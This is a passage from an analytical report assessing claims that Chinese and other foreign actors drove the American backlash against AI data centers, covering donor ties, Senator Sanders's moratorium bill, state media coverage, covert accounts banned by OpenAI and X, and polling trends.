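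Masley calls this "an incredibly silly framing." The ClimateWorks grant was a single payment of $1 million in 2018, before the AI data center boom, and Oak's environment program gave out $65 million the following year. China was then the largest public financier of coal power in the developing world. A ClimateWorks study found that if the Belt and Road countries kept growing in carbon-intensive ways, they could account for two-thirds of global emissions by 2050. A climate foundation had good reason to want Chinese banks to stop financing coal plants, and persuading them would have been hard without working with the government. In 2021 Xi Jinping announced that China would build no new coal plants abroad. Masley suggests that the campaign may have helped, though its effect is hard to separate from that of other pressures on Beijing.

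Masley's argument is more convincing. BPI needs evidence that Beijing influenced Oak, but these grants are evidence that Oak was trying to influence Beijing. It is reasonable to worry that a foundation working in China might avoid offending officials there, but that would more likely lead it to keep quiet about China than to fund American environmental groups, some of which were fighting pipelines long before data centers became an issue.

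CIFF, which BPI doesn't discuss by name, is a better candidate for a donor with ties to China. APT says that CIFF's chief executive belongs to an organization overseen by senior Chinese leaders, has received a "Friendship Award" from a Communist Party official and holds a position in a Belt and Road environmental coalition. According to the Montana Department of Justice letter, CIFF is registered as a nongovernmental organization in China and has former party officials on its board. Masley writes that none of the European donors except possibly Oak has "a meaningful connection to China," but he doesn't address these claims.

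Even so, CIFF is a poor explanation for the campaign against data centers. The only money from Hohn in the Washington Free Beacon's breakdown is the $200,000 for Extinction Rebellion, about 0.5 percent of the $39 million. In October 2025, two months before the coalition letter, CIFF announced that it would stop funding US groups. APT and the attorneys general cite ties between CIFF and Chinese institutions, but they do not cite any Chinese money or instructions behind its American grants.

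### From the coalition letter to Sanders's bill

Food & Water Watch, which organized the letter of December 8, 2025, doesn't appear in the Washington Free Beacon's breakdown of foreign money. The signatories asked for a halt to approving and building data centers "until adequate regulations can be enacted." They complained mainly about electricity, water, pollution and utility bills, and more briefly about jobs lost to AI.

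About 35 of the 231 signatories were national organizations. Many of the rest were small local groups, a large share of them from New York. The local groups included a church in Tampa, a Florida acupuncture business, a Long Island hiking club and an Iowa group called 100 Grannies. At least eight signatories had received money from APT's six donors. These were the seven in the table and Physicians for Social Responsibility, which Sutherland lists as a KR grantee. There may well be more, since the donors have funded hundreds of groups.

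Masley searched the list for a different connection and found two signatories with loose ties to Singham's network. They were the Institute for Policy Studies, whose links to Singham and Evans are described above, and Progressive Democrats of America, which has a CodePink co-founder on its advisory board and once had Evans as a director. CodePink, the People's Forum and Tricontinental didn't sign. Masley searched public records alone, so he could have missed something, and his count doesn't cover the European money. But his findings make it hard to describe the letter as a project of Singham's network.

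The Wyss Foundation gave $1,255,000 in 2024 to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for tighter financial regulation. That organization signed the letter, and Sanders introduced his moratorium bill 107 days later. BPI calls this "the cleanest single chain in the public record" connecting foreign money to the bill.

Wyss's grant could have produced the bill only if Americans for Financial Reform signed the letter because of the grant and its signature influenced Sanders. BPI offers no evidence for either. Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR Joins Nationwide Push Demanding Congress Pass a Moratorium* (2025) describes the effort as led by Food & Water Watch, and the letter would have been much the same with 230 signatories.

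The coalition as a whole probably influenced Sanders, though the 107 days between the letter and his bill aren't the best evidence for it. *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025) reports that he endorsed a national moratorium on December 16, eight days after the letter, and was probably the first member of Congress to do so. He introduced a bill 99 days later. Masley thinks three and a half months is a long time for a process that BPI treats as suspiciously efficient. Congressional staff can draft a bill much faster when a senator is in a hurry.

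The coalition may have given Sanders the idea of a moratorium, or a good moment to propose one, but he also had his own, somewhat different reasons for wanting it. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders calls for halt on AI data center construction* reports that in his December video he asked who was pushing AI, what it would do to workers and what would happen to children who rely on it for emotional support. He wrote that a pause would "give democracy a chance to catch up." In February, after Denver's mayor announced a moratorium, Sanders recalled in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that people had considered his proposal "radical, fringe and Luddite." He agreed with local officials about land, water and electricity but added that these weren't the only concerns.

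### What the bill would do

BPI writes that the letter's demands "track closely" with the main section of the bill, which is partly right. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws to protect electricity customers and the environment, as the coalition wanted. The halt would cover sites used to develop or run AI models at scale, and some other sites above 20 megawatts with especially dense or liquid-cooled equipment.

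But Sanders set many conditions that aren't in the environmental groups' letter. The federal government would have to approve AI products before companies released them. Companies would have to share the wealth from AI with the public, and new laws would have to prevent AI from displacing workers. Affected communities would get the power to reject a data center, and any center that went ahead would have to create union jobs and do without government subsidies. Congress would also have to end the moratorium explicitly.

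The bill's stated reasons come mostly from the American technology industry. Its findings quote Elon Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Bill Gates and others on the dangers of AI or the jobs it could eliminate. They also quote the 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. A senator could have compiled these quotations from American newspapers alone.

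The bill's export ban, cited earlier as evidence against Chinese influence, is broad. It would apply to chips, computers, networking equipment and storage systems sent abroad for use in AI data centers, or for training or running AI at scale, unless the receiving country had laws comparable to those the bill requires of the United States. It would also cover reexports, in which a buyer in one country sends the equipment on to another, and transfers within a country. The ban would take effect as soon as the bill became law.

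China already reviews AI models for political content before release, but it would have trouble meeting conditions on union labor and community consent. Most American allies would too, and Sanders didn't single out China. Beijing might accept losing American hardware in exchange for a halt to American construction, though it would do better under a bill without the export ban.

### The April panel

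Sanders held his public discussion of AI's "existential threat" on April 29, five weeks after introducing the bill. That was too late to have influenced the drafting, though BPI describes the event as the culmination of an influence campaign. The Chinese speakers joined online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The other two panelists were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal.

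Of the two Chinese speakers, Xue Lan has the clearer government role. He holds an advisory post as a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, and chairs the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. He also leads Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, and co-wrote a 2024 paper in *Science* on extreme AI risks with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

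Zeng Yi heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI and warned the UN Security Council about existential risk in 2023. BPI's evidence about him consists mostly of articles and interviews in Chinese state media, including a 2022 *China Daily* article that used one of Xi Jinping's foreign policy slogans. BPI doesn't list a government post for Zeng comparable to Xue's.

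The phrase BPI and Cotton use, "Chinese government affiliates," is therefore accurate for Xue but less clearly so for Zeng. Listeners had good reason to want to know about Xue's state roles, because a government adviser, whatever his scientific standing, may not feel free to contradict his government in public. But Xue's affiliation doesn't show that Beijing arranged the invitation.

Masley suggests a more ordinary explanation. By the spring Sanders had talked with many people who worry that AI could cause human extinction, and he had adopted Tegmark's idea of an international treaty modeled on Cold War nuclear agreements. Anyone looking for Chinese experts for such a discussion would soon have come across Xue and Zeng. This is Masley's inference, but it fits what the panelists were known for. Sanders defended the invitations by arguing that if Trump could meet Xi, "leading scientists in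 America can sit down with leading scientists in China," as Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported.

The discussion was titled "Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence and International Cooperation" (Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, 2026). Xue called the idea of an AI race between the United States and China "an inaccurate narrative" and proposed "safe zones" for cooperation on safety. He also said the international community had been "not very effective" in dealing with AI's threats, according to Responsible Statecraft. Krueger compared developing superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at every task) to "summoning an alien species." Masley points out that the panel wasn't about data centers.

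Xue's remark about the race suits Beijing, which would like Washington to relax its restrictions. To strengthen the connection, BPI cites an interview he gave to CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, in which he argued that American chip controls were counterproductive. BPI says the interview took place less than three months before the panel. Its own dates, February 20, 2025 and April 29, 2026, are more than 14 months apart. Xue may well have held the same opinion throughout, but Sanders's bill would tighten the controls he criticized.

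### Where the bill stands

Most lawmakers in both parties responded coolly to the bill, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee the day Sanders introduced it, and it was still there in August, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. The print of Representative Ocasio-Cortez's matching House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), is dated June 4. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

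The coalition has grown faster than support in Congress. On June 11, the day after Cotton sent his letter, more than 520 organizations signed a new call for a national moratorium, this time on hyperscale data centers, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). That was more than twice the number that signed in December.

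## State media and covert accounts online

Chinese state media have openly criticized American data centers since at least October 2025, and Russian and Iranian outlets have joined in. In the winter of 2025–26, fake accounts probably run by a Chinese contractor also posed as Americans angry about their electricity bills. Investigators found almost no sign that real people read the accounts' posts.

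### What the state outlets published

The Bitcoin Policy Institute (BPI) writes that Beijing's English-language outlets are "openly campaigning against US AI data centers." It cites examples from the broadcaster CGTN and the newspapers *China Daily* and *Global Times*, along with coverage from Russia's state broadcaster, RT. *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* gives more examples. Alethea, a company that monitors online threats for corporate clients, published the study in July 2026 and updated it in August.

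| Outlet | Date | What it published |
|---|---|---|
| CGTN | October 2025 | A video blaming "energy-hungry data centers" for higher energy prices on the West Coast, in the Mid-Atlantic and in New England |
| *China Daily* | March 2026 | An article calling data centers' demand for power "a new source of economic strain" |
| *Global Times* | April 2026 | Coverage of the "difficult birth" of US data centers, which it blamed on "unilateralist policies" and dependence on Chinese electrical equipment |
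| RT | First half of 2026 | A segment on communities fighting data centers, and an article calling the US buildout a bubble about to burst |
| A Chinese state newspaper | First half of 2026 | A satellite image of a data center in Gainesville, Virginia, with a warning that AI threatens Americans' finances and well-being |

Richards found that Chinese outlets were often repackaging Western reporting. Editors could do this without an order from Beijing. According to Alethea, RT's social media channels also shared clips of the American commentator Tucker Carlson claiming that data centers would leave towns with "no power left for residents."

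Chinese state editors choose which American stories to repeat, and they have obvious political reasons to pick unflattering ones. But their choices fit a general habit of publicizing American problems at least as well as they fit a plan to stop data center construction. The *Global Times* coverage fits such a plan especially poorly, because a reader who believed it would be more likely to want freer trade in Chinese electrical equipment than a moratorium on data centers.

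BPI's main argument for a plan is the "asymmetry" between Beijing's warnings to Americans about data centers and its subsidies for its own. BPI notes that *Global Times* celebrated a "week of breakthroughs" in Chinese AI models in the same month that it criticized American data centers. Alethea's work suggests a simpler explanation for at least some of the contrast. Beijing may want to look better than its rival, and would then praise its own projects and disparage American ones whether or not it hoped to block any. About 46 Chinese state media articles presented China's buildout as a success and the American one as a failure, and Chinese-language news sites told readers in China much the same thing. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that Chinese state media seem much more intent on promoting Chinese data centers than on attacking American ones.

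Iranian outlets tied data centers to pollution, claimed that American data centers had Israeli links, and presented the public backlash as a failure of the Trump administration.

Alethea counted roughly 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June 2026, or about four a day across all three countries. *The New York Times* covered the study on July 9 and noted that the mentions were a small fraction of each country's AI coverage, according to Masley. Alethea's August summary describes the 700 as outlets "pushing anti-data-center narratives," but a note further down the same page describes them only as mentions of data centers, so some may have been neutral. Neither Alethea nor BPI gives audience figures for the coverage, so the count doesn't show how many Americans saw it.

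### The accounts OpenAI banned

The most detailed evidence of covert Chinese activity comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), where PRC stands for the People's Republic of China. OpenAI published the report on the same day as Cotton's letter, which doesn't cite it. The company banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, which it named "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs."

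OpenAI could read the prompts that the Data Center Bandwagon operators typed into ChatGPT. They wrote in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and asked for English comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. They connected through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. They also had ChatGPT edit their internal work reports, which discussed how to build believable accounts and avoid detection. OpenAI concluded that they were probably the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial-level government clients. It doesn't name the company or the clients or reproduce the work reports, so outsiders can't check this conclusion.

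Chinese authorities have used private companies for such work before. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a German Marshall Fund report, discusses leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The documents showed extensive AI-assisted operations on Western social media.

Most of the data center posts concerned the capacity auction, an obscure part of the electricity market. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks, and customers eventually bear the cost. The operators used fake accounts on X to post comments and cartoons blaming data centers for the rising price, with hashtags such as #capacityauction and links to real news articles.

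The complaint had a factual basis. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that PJM's auction for 2027–28 hit its price cap of $333.44 per megawatt-day and still fell short of the reliability target. The operators lied mainly about who they were, but one item may also have misrepresented its publisher. *The New York Times*, quoted in Slashdot's *China, Russia and Others Seek To Inflame Debate Over AI Data Centers*, described a comic strip of a cigar-smoking tycoon that was "made to look as if it had been published by a Maryland news outlet." OpenAI writes only that the operators wanted comic strips based on a regional newspaper's reporting, which is less serious than forging the newspaper's name.

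Data centers were only part of this team's work. It also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad, including Li Ying, known online as "Teacher Li," though ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him. The operators also posed as Chinese immigrants and urged a former Chinese police officer living in the United States to talk about America's "dark side." The team might be a contractor working through a list of topics, given this range of tasks, but the range doesn't show who put data centers on the list or whether a government client asked for them.

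The Tech and Tariffs cluster has less to do with data centers. Its operators made comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and ambitions to dominate technology. They specified that the cartoons should show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. One operator called the accounts a "water army," a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. The operators' vocabulary resembled that of China's police agencies, but OpenAI couldn't establish who employed them. OpenAI also linked the cluster to a network of fake accounts on X that falsely claimed hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data. It based that link on the accounts reposting one another and quoting the same unrelated post within hours.

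### How OpenAI judged the effect

An influence operation "breaks out" when its message spreads beyond the accounts that planted it. OpenAI used the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, now its head of threat investigations, devised in 2020. The scale ranks operations in six categories by how far their material spreads. In Category One, posts stay within one community on one platform. In higher categories, they spread between communities and platforms, then reach the mainstream press or are amplified by a celebrity. An operation reaches Category Six if it provokes a policy response or a call for violence.

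The scale has a practical advantage over counting likes, because an operation's own accounts can like and repost each other's material. An investigator using it looks for real people or news outlets that picked up the message. But it doesn't measure whether a post that reached a large audience changed anyone's mind.

OpenAI placed the operation in Category One, in a passage mainly about Tech and Tariffs. It wrote that neither of the two clusters seemed to have gained much authentic engagement, and it found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" for the data center material. According to NPR, Nimmo told reporters that the debate already existed and that his team "didn't see any signs that they succeeded."

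OpenAI has an interest in this subject because it needs enormous data centers and benefits if the public associates their opponents with China. In its report, OpenAI calls AI infrastructure a foundation of "the broader democratic AI ecosystem," which is an advocate's language. That interest is a reason for caution about how OpenAI describes the threat, but it makes the finding that the operation had little effect more believable, because a company looking for a foreign scapegoat would have preferred to find that the operation succeeded.

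The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, made the operation sound more official than OpenAI had. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) attributed it to "operators working on behalf of Beijing." "Beijing" usually means the central government, and OpenAI didn't find that the central government had ordered the posts. But provincial governments are part of the Chinese state, so if OpenAI is right about the clients, it would also be wrong to call the contractor purely private.

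Linvill doubts that it did. According to Masley, he argued that if China's government were serious about secretly shaping the debate, it probably wouldn't use OpenAI's own product. His argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because governments sometimes hire careless contractors. OpenAI said it couldn't tell why the operators had chosen an American model.

### The bot farm on X

On August 27, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, roughly 200 of which had posted about AI and energy. Much of the announcement probably concerned the same operation OpenAI had described in June, so it may not independently confirm OpenAI's findings, despite its far larger scale. The sample images X released had already appeared in OpenAI's report, according to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*. X also described the accounts in words similar to OpenAI's,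 saying they could "manipulate a legitimate debate" about American AI.

Linvill searched a Clemson archive of suspended X accounts for the hashtag #capacityauction, which was visible in X's screenshots, and found 90 posts, all from January. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, and at least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill told Business Insider, as TNW reported. He called the episode a "non-story." X's announcement had 3.2 million views within days, which means many more people learned of the campaign from the announcement than from the posts.

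Linvill's search depended on one hashtag and found 59 accounts, fewer than a third of the 200 that X mentioned. Some of the rest may have used other hashtags or none, and a few could have reached more people. X could clear this up, but it hasn't named the accounts, given figures for their reach or explained why it thinks they are Chinese. Nor has it disclosed what the other 199,800 accounts were doing, so they may have nothing to do with data centers.

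Renée DiResta, a former research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online manipulation, complained that politicians were already turning 200 accounts into 200,000. Her general rule, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, is that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact." Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman who served on the House Intelligence Committee, was more alarmed. He said the evidence shows that China is waging an online campaign against data centers, Deseret News (2026) reported. His view is compatible with DiResta's if "waging" a campaign means only attempting to influence people, whether or not it succeeds.

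Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told Business Insider that every report he had seen on Chinese data center propaganda came from a Big Tech company with a "vested interest" in the buildout. X's owner, Elon Musk, also runs companies that depend on data centers. Alethea isn't a Big Tech company, but it also has a commercial interest, and its July post ends by offering its services to companies that might face similar campaigns.

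### Russian forgeries and pages run for clicks

Alethea's clearest examples of covert activity are Russian and concern a data center in Armenia. The Russian operation Storm-1516 fabricated two stories about a facility that the American company Firebird was building in Hrazdan. One, on a site imitating the technology news outlet TechCrunch, predicted a magnitude 7.4 earthquake there within 35 days. The other imitated Gizmodo, carried a real journalist's name and claimed that the local power supply couldn't support the project.

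The security company Recorded Future, which calls the same operation CopyCop, had found a third forgery by July 13. It impersonated an official Iranian military communication and argued that the data center was a legitimate target. *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia* found that reach grew substantially over the three forgeries, so this operation may have been more successful than the Chinese one. But Recorded Future attributes the campaign to Russia's wish to stop Armenia from moving closer to the West. The campaign shows that Russian operators will forge news about data centers when it suits them, but it is little evidence that they have influenced zoning disputes in Virginia or Ohio.

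Alethea's other Russian example, which does concern the United States, is a post titled "America against data centers" by Rybar, a pro-Kremlin channel on the messaging app Telegram. The post covered noise, floodlights, water use and rising bills. Alethea lists Rybar among covert operations, though the channel posts under its own name, and notes its links to a Russian state-owned company under US sanctions. Rybar also dismissed OpenAI's June report and called the American opposition "organic." American researchers have also concluded, for better reasons, that the opposition is organic.

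The Facebook posts that look most like a foreign campaign may have no political purpose. Alethea found pages called "Life in Oklahoma" and "Only in Montana" that shared AI-generated images attacking data centers, and traced the pages to anonymous operators in Bangladesh. It also found TikTok accounts posting nearly identical videos with AI narration. The videos followed a template that Alethea had seen in content farms, which mass-produce posts to earn money from engagement. 404 Media has also reported on people using AI to make anti-data-center posts for engagement.

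Such pages mislead readers, who may think a neighbor in Oklahoma is upset. Their operators probably chose data centers because the subject was already popular, so the pages are partly a result of the backlash, though they could also strengthen it. Alethea claims a hundred AI-narrated videos shown in the same zip code can move opinion, but offers no test of this.

The same problem affects a list of posts that pro-AI groups gave to Axios in June. The posts came from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland. The African account posted about a Meta data center in Georgia and its neighbors' failing water supply, drawing on reporting like that in *The New York Times*. None of the accounts is in China, though an account's location is weak evidence of who directs it. Masley found no pattern in where such accounts come from and thinks their operators mostly want money.

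ScheerPost's *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms* (2026) objected that studies like Alethea's could make genuine opposition look foreign. Alethea describes the opposition as real and homegrown, and writes that foreign states "did not create this grievance." But it also reports "coordinated campaigns" from Russia, China and Iran. "Coordinated" here means that Alethea's software, Artemis, classified the pattern of posting as artificial. Alethea doesn't explain how the software does this. Apart from the ChatGPT operation that OpenAI had already reported, Alethea's Chinese examples are mostly open state media.

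### The rare earth precedent

The accounts described earlier, which posed as Texans opposed to rare-earth plants in 2022, belonged to a network that researchers call Dragonbridge or Spamouflage. Rare earths are metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and China dominates the industry. The network first attacked the Australian company Lynas, which was planning a processing plant in Texas. After news of further production in North America, it also attacked the Canadian company Appia and USA Rare Earth.

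According to OpenAI, the security firm Mandiant and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute both concluded that the network was meant to damage competitors to China's rare earth industry.

The rare earth case makes it more plausible that someone in China would pose as Americans to oppose a strategically important industry. OpenAI points out that the Chinese government's five-year plan had made high-end rare earth materials a priority shortly before that campaign, just as newer plans have done for AI. But OpenAI uses the comparison mainly to explain the attacks on its own reputation. The rare earth accounts attacked particular companies and plants with frightening health claims, which could matter at a permit hearing, whereas the data center posts that OpenAI describes complained about electricity prices in general. Mandiant found that the rare earth campaign attracted little attention,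 so it is not a precedent for successfully influencing Americans.

### What these methods would miss

Outside specialists have found little beyond these cases. "We haven't found much," Linvill told NPR in June, and he said China's networks of automated accounts were posting little about data centers. According to Masley, Dina Sadek, an analyst at Graphika, which maps online networks, said research shows that domestic actors are leading the online reaction against data centers. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, reported in May that the idea of China meaningfully driving the backlash was far-fetched.

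The methods behind these judgments each have a large blind spot. OpenAI can see operators only if they use its products. It reported in February that China's strategy for covert online operations favors Chinese AI models that run on the operators' own computers, so a team following that strategy would not appear in OpenAI's records. Linvill's archive covers X, but residents fighting a data center may organize in private Facebook groups and chats that researchers can't search.

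One of the work reports that the Data Center Bandwagon team gave ChatGPT recommended building "real, trustworthy and daily life personas" on Facebook, keeping backup accounts, and combining ordinary posts with paid advertising. The data center posts that OpenAI documented were on X, and OpenAI doesn't describe what, if anything, the team did on Facebook. The work report may have been a sales pitch or a plan that the team never carried out.

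Secret payments would be harder still to detect. An American influencer paid to criticize data centers would have a real name, a real audience and a normal posting history, so software that looks for fake accounts would not flag the account. Such arrangements exist on the other side of the AI debate. Capelouto cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to portray China as a technological threat. Investigators usually learn of hidden payments from bank records, leaks or people who turned down an offer. GoLaxy's activities also came to light through its internal documents.

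Finding no engagement can also be misleading, because a network whose posts are almost all ignored may occasionally produce one that spreads. DiResta and colleagues examined six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 midterm elections on Twitter (now X). Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 84 percent got no likes, but the most popular got 31,303 engagements. One widely shared post about data centers could matter more than thousands that nobody read, and investigators who saw only part of a network could miss it.

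Fewer people now look for covert accounts. The Stanford Internet Observatory has closed, the Trump administration has dismantled the State Department office that countered foreign propaganda, and by early 2024 X had largely withdrawn from the arrangements platforms used to share information about fake networks. DiResta has a stake in defending the observatory, where she worked, but X's August announcement supports her complaint. In 2022 Twitter gave outside researchers the posts from all six networks, and they published their analysis within a week, but for the 200 accounts that posted about AI and energy, Linvill had to start from a hashtag in a screenshot.

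## Whether foreign-linked activity changed opinion or local decisions

Americans turned against local data centers in little more than a year. The shift began months before most of the foreign-linked material on the subject appeared, so a foreign campaign almost certainly didn't start the backlash, though it could have added to it later. The best evidence that anyone with ties to Neville Roy Singham affected a local decision comes from Prince George's County, Maryland, where the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL) ran a large petition drive before the county paused data center permits. The PSL's leaders overlap with those of Singham-funded groups.

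### How far opinion moved

Heatmap, an energy and climate news site, has asked registered voters the same question four times. It tells them that data centers "house the servers that power the internet, apps, and artificial intelligence," then asks whether they would support or oppose one "being built near where you live." In August 2025, 44 percent were in favor and 42 percent against. By May 2026, support had fallen to 21 percent and opposition had risen to 71 percent, Pluribus News (2026) reported. In the May poll, 4,118 voters answered online after receiving a text message. In an August 2026 poll of 2,045 voters, 75 percent were opposed, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The share strongly in favor had dropped from 13 to 4 percent in a year.

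Gallup (2026) also found that 71 percent opposed "a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology" in telephone interviews with 1,000 adults on March 2–18. In the same survey, only 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant in their area (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Opposition to nuclear plants has never gone above 63 percent since Gallup first asked about them in 2001.

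Gallup's reference to AI probably didn't make much difference, though it could have put some people off. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports an April survey of 2,702 registered voters that used two descriptions of data centers, one of which left out AI. About 65 percent opposed local construction with either description.

Whether respondents can stay neutral seems to matter more. In June, Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI labs, found that 38 percent would support a data center near their home and 34 percent would oppose it, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). More than a quarter took neither side, compared with 3 percent in Gallup's poll, which offered only degrees of support and opposition. Many Americans may not have a firm opinion but lean against a data center when a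 pollster asks them to choose. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative*, also found that many were unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them. But even in Milltown's poll, 49 percent supported a moratorium and 16 percent opposed one.

Support fell similarly in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. The Bitcoin Policy Institute (BPI) cites a *Washington Post*–Schar School poll from April 2026 in which 35 percent of Virginians supported new data center construction, down from 69 percent in 2023. Two polls three years apart can't show when support fell, so they are of little use for testing whether foreign activity caused it.

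More recent national polls show a similar pattern. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49 percent in a survey ending in March to 61 percent in a June and July survey of 1,320 adult citizens. In November, 57 percent of voters were opposed, according to Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*. That is well below Heatmap's August figure, but results on this subject vary so much between pollsters that the difference doesn't show opposition has eased.

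### Both parties' voters, and their officials

Democrats are more opposed to data centers than Republicans, but most Republicans don't want one nearby either. In Gallup's March poll, 75 percent of Democrats, 74 percent of independents and 63 percent of Republicans were opposed. Fifty-six percent of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39 percent of Republicans. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports a wider gap from a Politico poll, in which 53 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters, but only 33 percent of Trump voters, opposed development within three miles of their home.

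The partisan gap is smaller on moratoria. In May, 66 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans told Heatmap they would back a national halt to construction. Rural voters were almost 10 points more likely than others to want a halt. This weakens the theory that left-wing activists created the opposition, because PSL's offices are mostly in cities and Singham's groups have little obvious appeal to rural Republicans.

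Officials within each party disagree about data centers. Missouri's Republican governor, Mike Kehoe, celebrated a $15 billion Google project in the town of New Florence, but people in and around the town were suing to stop an Amazon project across from it. An organizer there told Heatmap of the heavily Republican county, "They're turning up their nose at the White House's support." Mississippi's Republican governor, Tate Reeves, compared halting construction to "civilizational suicide," while Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed making data centers build their own power plants. Among Democrats, Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois announced a pause in data center tax breaks, but the governors of Maine and New York have resisted their own legislatures' moratoria.

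When Gallup asked opponents in April to explain their reasons in their own words, half mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18 percent who mentioned water and 18 percent who mentioned energy. About one in five cited effects on local life, such as traffic or the loss of land, and a similar share cited economic costs, including higher utility bills. Mike Greenfield, whose firm Embold Research conducts Heatmap's polls, thinks the growth in opposition is "mostly about energy costs," according to Pluribus News. But *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from the Salata Institute, a climate institute at Harvard, reports that the effect on community life matters more to many people.

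If Greenfield is right, the covert accounts at least chose the right subject, since most of their data center posts were about electricity prices. But people can also see from their own bills that they are paying more, without reading posts from fake accounts. One resident of Oneonta, New York, told a public meeting that his bill had risen from $250 in October 2025 to $529 the following July, NationofChange reported. Data centers may have caused little of that increase, especially since he compared two different seasons.

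### Which came first

Polls by Change Research and Heatmap show when support fell, which can be compared with the dates of the foreign-linked material. Embold Research, an arm of Change Research, ran Heatmap's polls. The questions in the two series differ slightly, with Change Research asking about the voter's "local area." Net support in the table is the share in favor minus the share opposed.

| Date of poll | Pollster | In favor | Opposed | Net support | Foreign-linked material since the previous poll |
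|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Change Research | 51% | 26% | +25 | No earlier poll |
| August 2025 | Heatmap | 44% | 42% | +2 | Articles in PSL's newspaper, from July at the latest |
| December 2025 | Change Research | 36% | 52% | −16 | A CGTN video in October; the first covert posts |
| February 2026 | Heatmap | 28% | 52% | −24 | More covert posts; a CodePink article in January |
| April 2026 | Change Research | About 25% | 65% | About −40 | A *China Daily* article in March |
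| May 2026 | Heatmap | 21% | 71% | −50 | *Global Times* coverage in April |

Net support fell by 23 points before CGTN's October video, the earliest state media item about American data centers that BPI cites. It fell another 18 points by early December. TechSpot reports that the covert accounts OpenAI banned were active from late 2025 to early 2026, so they can't have caused the first drop and could have affected only the end of the second.

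Net support fell by 4 or 5 points a month from March 2025 until February 2026. The decline did not visibly speed up in January, when the fake accounts were posting about the electricity market, but it reached roughly 6 to 8 points a month between February and May. Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media covered data centers in those months, but so did American newspapers, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced his moratorium bill in March. The polls can't separate these influences, and their margins of error are a few points, so a foreign effect of a point or two would not show up.

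Americans were making the main arguments before then. In Change Research's March 2025 poll, nearly a third of voters who gave a substantive open-ended answer mentioned energy demand. Others complained about water, and several named projects near them, including Elon Musk's AI supercomputer in Memphis. National news outlets covered AI's water use in May. That September, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, identified 130 transmission projects in seven states that utilities had planned solely to connect private data centers, NationofChange reported. More than 95 percent of the projects' cost of about $4.3 billion went into charges that all retail customers pay. A Chinese operator who wanted to blame data centers for electricity bills could have copied the argument from these American sources.

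Awareness of data centers also grew early. In early 2025, most voters told Change Research they had heard little or nothing about data centers being built in their communities. By mid-2025, about two-thirds had heard at least "some" about data centers, as projects by Meta, Google, Amazon and others became visible around the country.

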